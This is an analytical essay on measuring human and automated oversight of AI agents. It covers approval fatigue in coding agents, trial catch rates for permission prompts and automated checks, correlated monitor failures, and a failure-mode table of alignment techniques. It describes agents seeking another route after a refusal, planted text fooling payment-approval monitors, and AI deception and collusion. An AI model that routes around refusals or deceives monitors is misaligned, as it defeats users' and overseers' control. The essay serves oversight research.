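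Comparing catch rates alone can mislead, because an overseer who rejects everything catches 100% of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that tests of people who check AI work include true but surprising statements among the errors and count false alarms as well as hits. It also describes a correction for short tests. If someone catches all five planted errors, the hit rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite, so testers add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives 5.5/6, or about 92%.

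The same applies when an AI does the checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on language models that accept or reject recommendations, points out that a model's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because it has become more inclined to reject recommendations in general.

An interface can also change how much evidence people need before they make a judgment. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. Those who explored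 the evidence needed roughly as much as people who worked alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. Their evidence for that is limited because all the participants were laypeople, though some knew more than others about this kind of puzzle. Also, a hit in their experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI's mistake. They still show that two arrangements with the same accuracy can produce different errors, which neither a single score nor a description of the interface would reveal.

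For some outputs, people first have to agree on what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that anyone measuring how well overseers detect unfairness has to choose a standard of fairness. One manager may object whenever non-native speakers score lower on average, while another may object only when equally suitable applicants receive different scores. The same objection could count as a hit under the first manager's standard and a false alarm under the second's. The template has no separate field for this standard.

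### Testing the form on independent users

Gaube and colleagues report that the template helped in all four cases by clarifying responsibilities and bringing up risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. The evidence is weak because small teams of co-authors, who had expertise in each field and knew what the template was for, filled in the forms. The paper also reports no comparison with experts who discussed the same systems without the template, so an hour of ordinary conversation might have revealed the same problem in hiring.

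A completed form also doesn't show that the oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor can quickly confirm that there is a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether overseers press it when they should. Experiments cost much more, and their results may not apply elsewhere. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option. Free-text fields leave room for that argument. The hiring form says that overseers decide according to their training, duties and discretion, which is true of nearly any office.

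No published study appears to have tested whether independent users fill in the template the same way, and nobody outside the original group appears to have published a completed form. The four existing forms can't be used to measure agreement because only one team worked on each domain. They do suggest that users will move information between headings, since all four put the composition of the oversight team under personnel, while the blank template puts it under organisation.

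Gaube and colleagues deliberately left differences between the forms to show that the template is flexible. This suits a hospital that wants to think through its own system, but an authority comparing two hospitals needs the same information in the same place on both forms.

Researchers could use methods from neighbouring fields to test whether raters agree. For *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, an outside researcher re-rated a random sample of the entries using a self-contained brief, without seeing the author's ratings. The scoring guide in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds a practice round on a paper outside the sample. It also uses weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

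To test the template, researchers might write briefs on 20 oversight arrangements and have two people independently fill in a form for each, after practising on another case. Measuring their agreement with kappa requires fixed categories, so someone else would have to code the free-text answers, recording details such as who the real-time overseer is and whether that person can stop an output before it takes effect. Researchers could then give all 40 forms to new readers and ask them to pair the ones that describe the same arrangement. If readers often failed, the template would be little help in recognising when two proposals are the same idea.

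Limits that people set in advance would be a good test case for the template, which has no obvious place for them. One user might put a rule that blocks certain commands under the AI system, while another might put it under oversight technology. Such limits may become more important as AI agents take on more work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that monitoring and reacting reach structural limits with agents. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment.

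Researchers should calculate agreement separately for each field, because an average could hide large differences between fields. Users would probably agree on whether there is a stop button but disagree on how overseers assess risk. For fields with low agreement, the template could offer a short list of options instead of free text.

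## The approval prompt as an oversight anti-pattern

A completed template can record that a person approves every action an AI system takes, but not whether that person still reads the requests. The approval prompts of AI agents are the best-documented case in which people stop reading. *Ask Every Time* is an invented name for a design in which an agent stops before each action that might matter and waits for approval, and approval fatigue is one of its effects.

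Developers have good reasons to use approval prompts. Nothing happens until a person agrees, that person usually knows best what they wanted, and a prompt is easy to build. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes asking before every file change and command as "a safe default". A company that asks every time can also truthfully tell customers and regulators that a human is in the loop.

### From control rooms to coding agents

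"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying problem in automated industrial plants. The operator of such a plant has to check that the automation is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires an understanding of the process. Both fade without practice, and a reliable plant gives the operator very little, so better automation leaves the operator less prepared for the rare failure.

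Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. Their account has four main parts, which a developer might experience like this:

1. *Repetition*: The agent asks whether it may run some tests, and the developer reads the command and agrees. After forty harmless requests, reading has never made a difference, while agreeing has always let the work continue.
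2. *Overload*: The agent works faster than the developer can follow. To judge a command, the developer may need to remember the plan, several earlier commands and the contents of a file, but the prompt shows a single line.
3. *Automation bias*: People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A developer who doesn't quite understand a command assumes that the agent does.
4. *Loss of skill*: The developer now writes less code and gets worse at spotting bad code, so more of the commands become hard to judge.

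Mitchell and colleagues add that the process could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. They present this as a risk rather than an observed effect.

Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, but the evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is weaker. It consists largely of developers' own reports and studies of related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

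### What Anthropic measured

The best evidence on repetition comes from Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%.

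Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, a figure measured in ordinary use of Claude Code, not in the trial. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful developer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command does.

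Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked harmless actions in the trial. The closest figure is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published five months earlier. The version of auto mode then in use wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. If auto mode was about as selective in the trial, it did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately. But without knowing how often the testers blocked harmless actions, we can't tell whether they were bad at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones or just very inclined to approve.

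Auto mode's own catch rate depends heavily on the test. The earlier post reports that it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the miss rate was as high as 81%. The commands in the trial may have been unusually easy for auto mode to catch, because it checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and the commands the experimenters inserted presumably had little to do with the testers' tasks. When a real agent oversteps, the action often looks like part of the task.

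The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But even the testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved so many. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work, cared little about a project that wasn't theirs, or not understood the commands. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, fast clickers may have been overrepresented among the testers who had already seen 50 prompts.

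Anthropic also compared some real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the trial, but users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask.

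### Months of reviewing

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline over months. It studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code contributions from AI agents to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human contributions to the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June 2025, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards other people.

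Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That inference is shaky because the agents received updates during the study, which may have improved their code, and better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Even at the end, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals, so reviewers were far from approving everything.

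Interviews give a better idea of what developers do instead of reading everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. When reviewing, they took several shortcuts:

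- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they knew little about.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, this developer had no earlier skill in Go to lose. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) points out that Bainbridge assumed people had once done every automated task themselves, but many systems today have been automatic from the start.

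Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews can't show how many errors either approach let through. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews, but this isn't independent support because Samir Passi co-authored both papers.

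Dropping the prompts and having people review the agent's work afterwards may not avoid the problem. The statistics tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues reviewed work this way and still called the task "boring" and "tedious". The study drew on twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. In week 9 the researchers introduced a new interface. Its filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more varied, and its page for sharing cases gave them a sense of community.

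Even with the new interface, some of the tutors' feedback was contradictory because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make that decision for an organisation. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers measured how the tutors experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught.

### When people do refuse

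Some approval prompts would fail even with an attentive reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. A careful person would probably agree, because the recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless. The prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from, which is the one fact that matters for the decision.

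Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
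| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt would tell the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may also have helped, but the difference from the plain log (29 harmful approvals compared with 39) could be due to chance. The better prompts also take longer to read, and the last one adds about 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description, or 28 minutes a day for someone who gets 100 requests. An agent can therefore show people the consequences of its actions only if it asks for approval much less often.

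But asking for approval less often may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including seven overreaching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In a second group, an AI model let routine actions through, so people saw only ten prompts, but they blocked no more of the overreaching actions (53.9%).

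Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue. It does show that people who see fewer prompts won't necessarily examine each one more carefully. Yan's definition of overreach is also strict, as one of the seven actions it covers was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% approved that call.

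With ordinary prompts, people stopped 45% of the harmful requests in Hossain's experiment and about 60% of the unrequested actions in Yan's, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. A likely reason is that bad requests were more common in the first two experiments, which gave people good reason to keep checking. Half of Hossain's requests and seven of Yan's 18 deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of prompts. The tasks and participants also differed, but experiments with many bad requests probably make approval prompts look more effective than they are in daily use.

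Approval is therefore most likely to work when there are few requests, the prompt shows the consequence alongside the original instruction, and the reviewer understands the subject and has time to read. A refusal must also stop the agent from getting the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses permission. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may soon get a request to run a script that does the same thing.

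### The entry for Ask Every Time

A full entry might read as follows. The signs of failure come mainly from Mitchell and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Ask Every Time |
| Related terms | Rubber-stamping, consent fatigue, approval fatigue |
| Context | An agent takes dozens of actions in a session. Nearly all are harmless, but a few could do damage that is hard to undo. |
| Why it attracts designers | The user has the last word, the prompt is cheap to build, and the company can say that a human is in the loop. |
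| How it fails | Reading rarely changes the outcome, so people stop reading. Those who do read often lack the facts to judge. Some turn the prompts off. |
| Signs that it is failing | People approve faster as the session goes on, or as fast for complicated actions as for simple ones. They refuse less and ask fewer questions. They create broad "always allow" rules. They approve dangerous requests planted as a test. |
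| Corrected solutions | Run the agent where most mistakes can do no lasting harm. Let an automated check handle routine actions. Ask people about plans and the few actions they can't undo, and show the consequences. Limit each "always allow" to one folder or task. |
| When approval works | Requests are few and informative, the reviewer has the knowledge and time to judge them and gains nothing by saying yes, and a refusal stops the action. |
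| Evidence of the problem | Strong that people approve dangerous requests, moderate that repetition makes this worse, weak that overseeing agents erodes skill (December 2026). |
| Evidence for the solutions | One large trial by the vendor for automated checks on clearly dangerous commands, one small experiment for informative prompts. Unknown for rare, severe failures. |
| What would count against it | After months of approving every action on their own projects, people still catch most planted dangerous requests. |
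| Related anti-pattern | Someone Else Is Watching |

Each of the corrected solutions can fail too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox, an isolated space for the agent to work in, protects users only if somebody has configured it correctly. Approving a plan instead of each step invites the shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed, because the agent may not follow the plan. Something else then has to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan.

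"Always allow" buttons need limits because people use them to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they did this, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The paper's alternative grants permission only within a stated boundary, so a careless click authorizes less.

The signs of failure can also be misread. An expert may approve faster because of experience, and refusals may become rarer because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well on whatever is measured. A reviewer who knows that the company records reading time can leave the prompt open for 20 seconds and then click "yes" without reading it.

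The evidence that Ask Every Time fails is stronger than the evidence that it is an anti-pattern, because catching 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than catching none. The prompts do net harm only if they replace something better or drive people to something worse. There is some evidence of the latter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some people do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

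Some of these users would have switched off any check, and reports of damage leave out the times when a prompt prevented it. Approval prompts may therefore be better than no safeguard. The case against them is stronger where the designer could have used a sandbox or an automated check instead.

### Green's argument against oversight requirements

A prompt can also do harm by leading people to accept a bad system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues this about laws that let public bodies use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. If so, requiring oversight gives officials a false sense of security when they adopt an algorithm and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable when it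 does harm.

Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that sometimes refuses valid claims. Critics object, but the office promises that a caseworker will approve every decision, and the purchase goes ahead. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office can blame the caseworker, who approved 200 decisions that day with two minutes for each. Without the promise of human approval, the office might have had to fix the software or do without it. In that case the approval step did net harm, even if the caseworker caught a few errors.

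The claim that people can't do the job is too strong as a general rule. In Hossain's experiment, people with the best prompt stopped three quarters of the harmful requests, though under favourable conditions. The claim does fit many arrangements in which a busy person approves a long series of mostly correct decisions.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what an office would have done without the requirement. The office might have rejected the software, or it might have used the software with no human involved, which could be worse. Records of such decisions would help, especially if they showed that officials dropped another safeguard because a person would approve each case.

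Green would require a public body, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review both. The office would therefore have to measure Ask Every Time's catch rate before relying on it. This takes time and money, and a small council may not be able to run its own trial, but several councils that use the same software could share one.

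### What an auditor could do with the entry

If auditors learned only the anti-pattern's name, checking for it could easily become a formality. A company would add a page on approval fatigue to its training slides, and the auditor would record the risk as addressed. Programmers have had names for bad code for decades and still leave most of it in place. Security researchers wrote about approval fatigue before AI agents became common, yet developers still built agents that asked for approval every time.

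Anthropic's history is more encouraging, though ambiguous. The company described approval fatigue in March 2026 and began making auto mode the default in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the change now covers every plan. But Anthropic also wanted its agents to work longer without interruption, so it might have made the change even if nobody had named the problem.

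The entry would be more useful if auditors used the signs of failure as tests. An auditor could compare approval times at the start and end of a shift and count the broad "always allow" rules. The auditor could also plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, changing only the text of the prompt so that a wrong approval does no damage. Even 20 planted requests would expose a bad case. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, the chance that they catch at least ten of the 20 is less than one in 5,000. The test should also include some unusual but harmless requests.

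The planted requests should appear on ordinary days over several months, because people who know an audit is under way will read more carefully. The auditor should also write new requests each time, or the company may train its staff to recognise the old ones.

Somebody also has to decide in advance what catch rate is high enough. A rate of 50% might be enough for edits to a restorable draft, but not for irreversible payments. No single threshold in the entry would suit every use, so a regulator or the company's customers would have to set one for each.

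## Two oversight arrangements compared through a catalog

A team choosing a safeguard for its coding agent could look up two options in an oversight catalog. In arrangement A, a person approves every action before the agent takes it. In arrangement B, an automated check reviews the agent's actions, and only selected ones go to a person. Claude Code's Manual mode resembles A, and its auto mode resembles B. They suit this comparison because Anthropic tested both on the same dangerous commands.

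Arrangement B is auto mode, as Anthropic describes it. The agent can read and search files, and edit those in its project, without any check, since developers can review the edits in the project's version history. Most other actions go to a second AI model. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

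### The two entries

| Field | A: a person approves every action | B: an automated check, with selected actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A coding agent on a developer's computer, with the developer present | The same, but the developer may be away for hours |
| Goal | Stop harmful or unwanted actions before they take effect | The same, with fewer interruptions |
| Who can intervene, and when | The developer, before each action | The AI check, before each action it reviews; the developer, when the agent asks or after repeated blocks |
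| Catch rate | 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | 89% of the same commands for the check alone; unknown for the whole arrangement |
| False alarms | Unknown; users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use | 0.4% of harmless actions, in an earlier version |
| Human time | One decision per action | One decision per action sent on; number unpublished |
| Known failures | Approval out of habit; broad "always allow" rules; prompts that omit the deciding fact | The check mistakes a vague request for permission; some actions skip the check |
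| Evidence | Trial with 1,053 paid testers (August 2026) | The same trial; 10,000 real actions for false alarms (March 2026) |

Comparing the fields side by side makes it easy to see that A's catch rate covers the whole arrangement, while B's covers only its automated part. Someone who read only the headline numbers would probably miss this difference.

"Every action" is also an exaggeration in practice. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. The 13.6% applies only to commands that still trigger a prompt. If such rules let half of the dangerous commands run without one, A would catch 6.8% of all dangerous commands.

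The comparison depends on both catch rates coming from the same test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports results for several automated approvers on two sets of test tasks. One approver blocked 10% of the commands in the first set and none in the second. Another blocked 38.9% of all commands in the second set, but it stopped the damaging command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked their harmless counterparts just as often. If a catalog took A's catch rate from one test and B's from another, the gap between the rates might mostly reflect differences between the tests.

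### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and all 10,000 go through the safeguard. A catches about 14 of the dangerous actions, while B's automated check catches 89. If B's false alarm rate is still 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,900 harmless actions.

B's catch rate depends on whether the person can overrule the check, which the description of B leaves out. If nobody can, B catches all 89. If a person decides whether to let each blocked action through, they see 129 requests, and each dangerous one they approve lowers B's catch rate.

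Anthropic's trial allows a rough estimate of how bad this could be. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had approved 800 of those 937. If the blocked commands had gone to people who judged them as the testers did, those people would have stopped only 137, or 13% of all the dangerous commands. That is slightly worse than A, because in B the person never sees the commands that the check lets through.

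| | A | B, nobody can overrule the check | B, a person decides on every blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 14 | 89 | 13 to 67 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 86 | 11 | 33 to 87 |
| Harmless actions stopped | Unknown, perhaps up to 290 | 40 | Up to 40 |
| Decisions for the person | 10,000 | None | 129 |
| Time for those decisions | About 45 hours | None | About 35 to 70 minutes |

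The upper figure of 67 assumes that people stop three quarters of the dangerous requests they see, as they did with the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The times come from the same experiment, in which people spent 16 seconds on a short prompt and 33 on the best one. Developers who approve out of habit are surely faster.

In practice, B would probably be closer to 67 than to 13. More than two thirds of the 129 requests would be dangerous, so the person would soon learn that a request is usually dangerous. Anthropic also limits what a user can overrule. The check never approves an action that would send secrets or private code outside, so a user who wants to take that action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

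Adding a reviewer who can overrule an objection makes an arrangement less annoying but less strict, as the automated check also shows. The check has two stages and blocks an action only if both flag it. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

### When both check every action

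A cautious team might want a person and an automated check to each review every action, with either able to stop it. The catalog has an entry for each safeguard, so the team might hope to calculate from the two entries how they perform together.

If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss a dangerous action is 0.864 × 0.11, or about 9.5%, so together they catch 90.5%. But the entries don't show that the mistakes are independent. At worst, the person catches only actions that the check would have caught anyway, and the combined rate stays at 89%. At best, the person's 13.6 catches in every 100 dangerous actions include all 11 that the check misses, and the combined rate is 100%. So even if both entries are accurate, the team can't tell from them whether 11 in every 100 dangerous actions will get through or none.

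Anthropic reports that testers in the trial refused six commands that auto mode allowed. Adding the 800 that only auto mode blocked and the 137 that both stopped gives 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. This is close to the worst case and below what we would expect if the two checks were independent. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials. This is probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and AI models, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published the commands.

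In the example with 10,000 actions, the person would catch about half a dangerous action beyond the 89 that the check already catches. The person's review would take 45 hours at 16 seconds per decision.

Even these joint counts may not hold in use. The testers had no reason to think anything else was checking the commands. A developer who knows about the automated check may rely on it and so add even less. The developer might add more if the check's output included the reasons for flagging a command. To find out, someone has to test the combination as people will use it.

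Engineers have known for decades that backups can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic test by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programs written by different AI models also tend to fail together. When researchers combined five of them by majority vote, reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' mistakes were independent.

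The sources reviewers read can matter more than the number of reviewers. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) describes three AI models that check a payment by reading the same invoice email. A forged email fools all three, so they are "one monitor counted three times". Zanolini tested twelve small models that checked payments against three different sources. Attacks that reliably got a fraud approved came through one of the sources and fooled only the models that read it. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. In the worst-case test, one planted note still defeated every possible rule for the twelve models, until Zanolini added an ordinary program that compares the fields of a payment and that persuasive text can't influence.

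The same reasoning applies to coding agents. A person who reads the same one-line command as the automated check will tend to miss the same problems, but one who looks up where a file's contents came from has evidence that the check lacks. Each catalog entry should therefore list what every reviewer can see. The template's signals field already does this for human overseers.

### A table of shared failures

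A team choosing a second safeguard needs to know which weaknesses it shares with the first, because those could make both fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques by the weaknesses they share. Alignment techniques are meant to make an AI system behave well, whereas oversight is for when it doesn't.

The starting point is *defence in depth*, the practice of using several safeguards so that the failure of one isn't a disaster. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If they always fail at the same time, nine of them are useless and the risk is still 10%.

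Dung and Mai then list seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing:

- *Cost*: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the AI so much, that developers won't use it.
- *Capability*: the AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- *Deception*: early in training, the AI learns to pretend that it shares human goals.
- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
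- *Spillover*: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the AI behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- *Checking*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Generalisation*: good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

For each technique, they considered from the literature whether each condition could defeat it. In the version of their table below, a cross means that it could and a question mark means that they were unsure:

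| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the AI's answers | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| AI feedback: another AI rates them | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
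| Representation engineering: researchers alter concepts inside the model | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI: the system explains and predicts but has no goals | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the result | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

The three cheapest techniques to add to current training methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five failure modes. A company that uses all three therefore has less protection than it would if the techniques failed independently. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since generalisation is the only condition that could make both fail. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them. They also recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which they think have the fewest failure modes, although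 companies may not want to pay for either.

This last recommendation is weakly supported. In the table, representation engineering has as few crosses as iterated amplification and costs much less. Dung and Mai also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although the table has no cross for either. Adding those two crosses would give it four failure modes. They also count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but the table has a question mark there.

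Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they tested nothing. Their paper includes no one else's ratings of the same techniques, so other experts might fill in the table differently. A cross also doesn't show how likely a failure is or whether two techniques would fail in the same cases. For example, two techniques might each miss one deceptive system in ten but miss different ones. Anthropic's joint counts provide this kind of information for A and B.

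Their paper doesn't cover monitoring, so it includes neither A nor B, but a catalog could use the same format for oversight. The next table compares A, the automated check and a sandbox. The crosses are judgements based on published descriptions and experiments.

| Condition | A person approves | Automated check | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes dozens of requests in a session | × | – | – |
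| The harmful action looks like part of the task | × | × | – |
| The deciding fact is in a file or web page, not in the command | × | × | – |
| The task requires access to live systems | – | – | × |

A person who approves each command shares both of the automated check's weaknesses. This fits the trial, where testers added only six commands to the 937. A sandbox shares neither weakness, but it can't protect a live system that the agent needs to change. A team could learn from this table that a sandbox is the better second safeguard for routine coding, and that changes to live systems need something else, such as a tested backup. Separate entries contain the same facts, but few readers would compare them line by line.

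The table would also help with safeguards that complement each other less than they seem to. Many developers carefully review the code an agent has written and may feel that this makes up for hasty approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can't catch all the resulting harm, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't know of any. They may use agents more, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people will be careful because they know the risk.

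### A stronger model and rarer disasters

Suppose a year later the team switches to a more capable model and lets it work on live systems. Dangerous actions fall from one in 100 to one in 100,000, but a single dangerous action can now destroy the company's customer records.

The goal in both entries stays the same, but the catch rates are no longer valid, because the new model's remaining mistakes may be much subtler than the commands planted in the trial. The check may also be weaker relative to the model it reviews. The team can't calculate a corrected value for the 89%, so it has to measure the rate again.

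The false alarm rate might stay at 0.4% if the harmless work is similar, but that produces about 400 false alarms in 100,000 actions, while the check catches at most one dangerous action. The person in B used to see more dangerous requests than harmless ones and now sees about 450 harmless requests for each dangerous one. People stop reading requests under those conditions, so B now has A's main weakness even though B's design hasn't changed.

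The field for who can intervene also needs checking. The developer can still refuse, but may no longer understand what the agent is doing well enough to know when to refuse. Human time per decision may rise for the same reason. The list of known failures is still worth reading, although it is probably incomplete, and the evidence is still a correct record of an old test.

The acceptable miss rate also has to fall as the possible damage grows. Missing 11% of dangerous actions may be acceptable when each miss loses the team an afternoon's work, but not when each one could ruin the company. To be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000, the team would need to plant about 3,000 realistic ones and have the check catch them all.

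This change of context has already begun. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute expected.

### Dates and reasons to withdraw an entry

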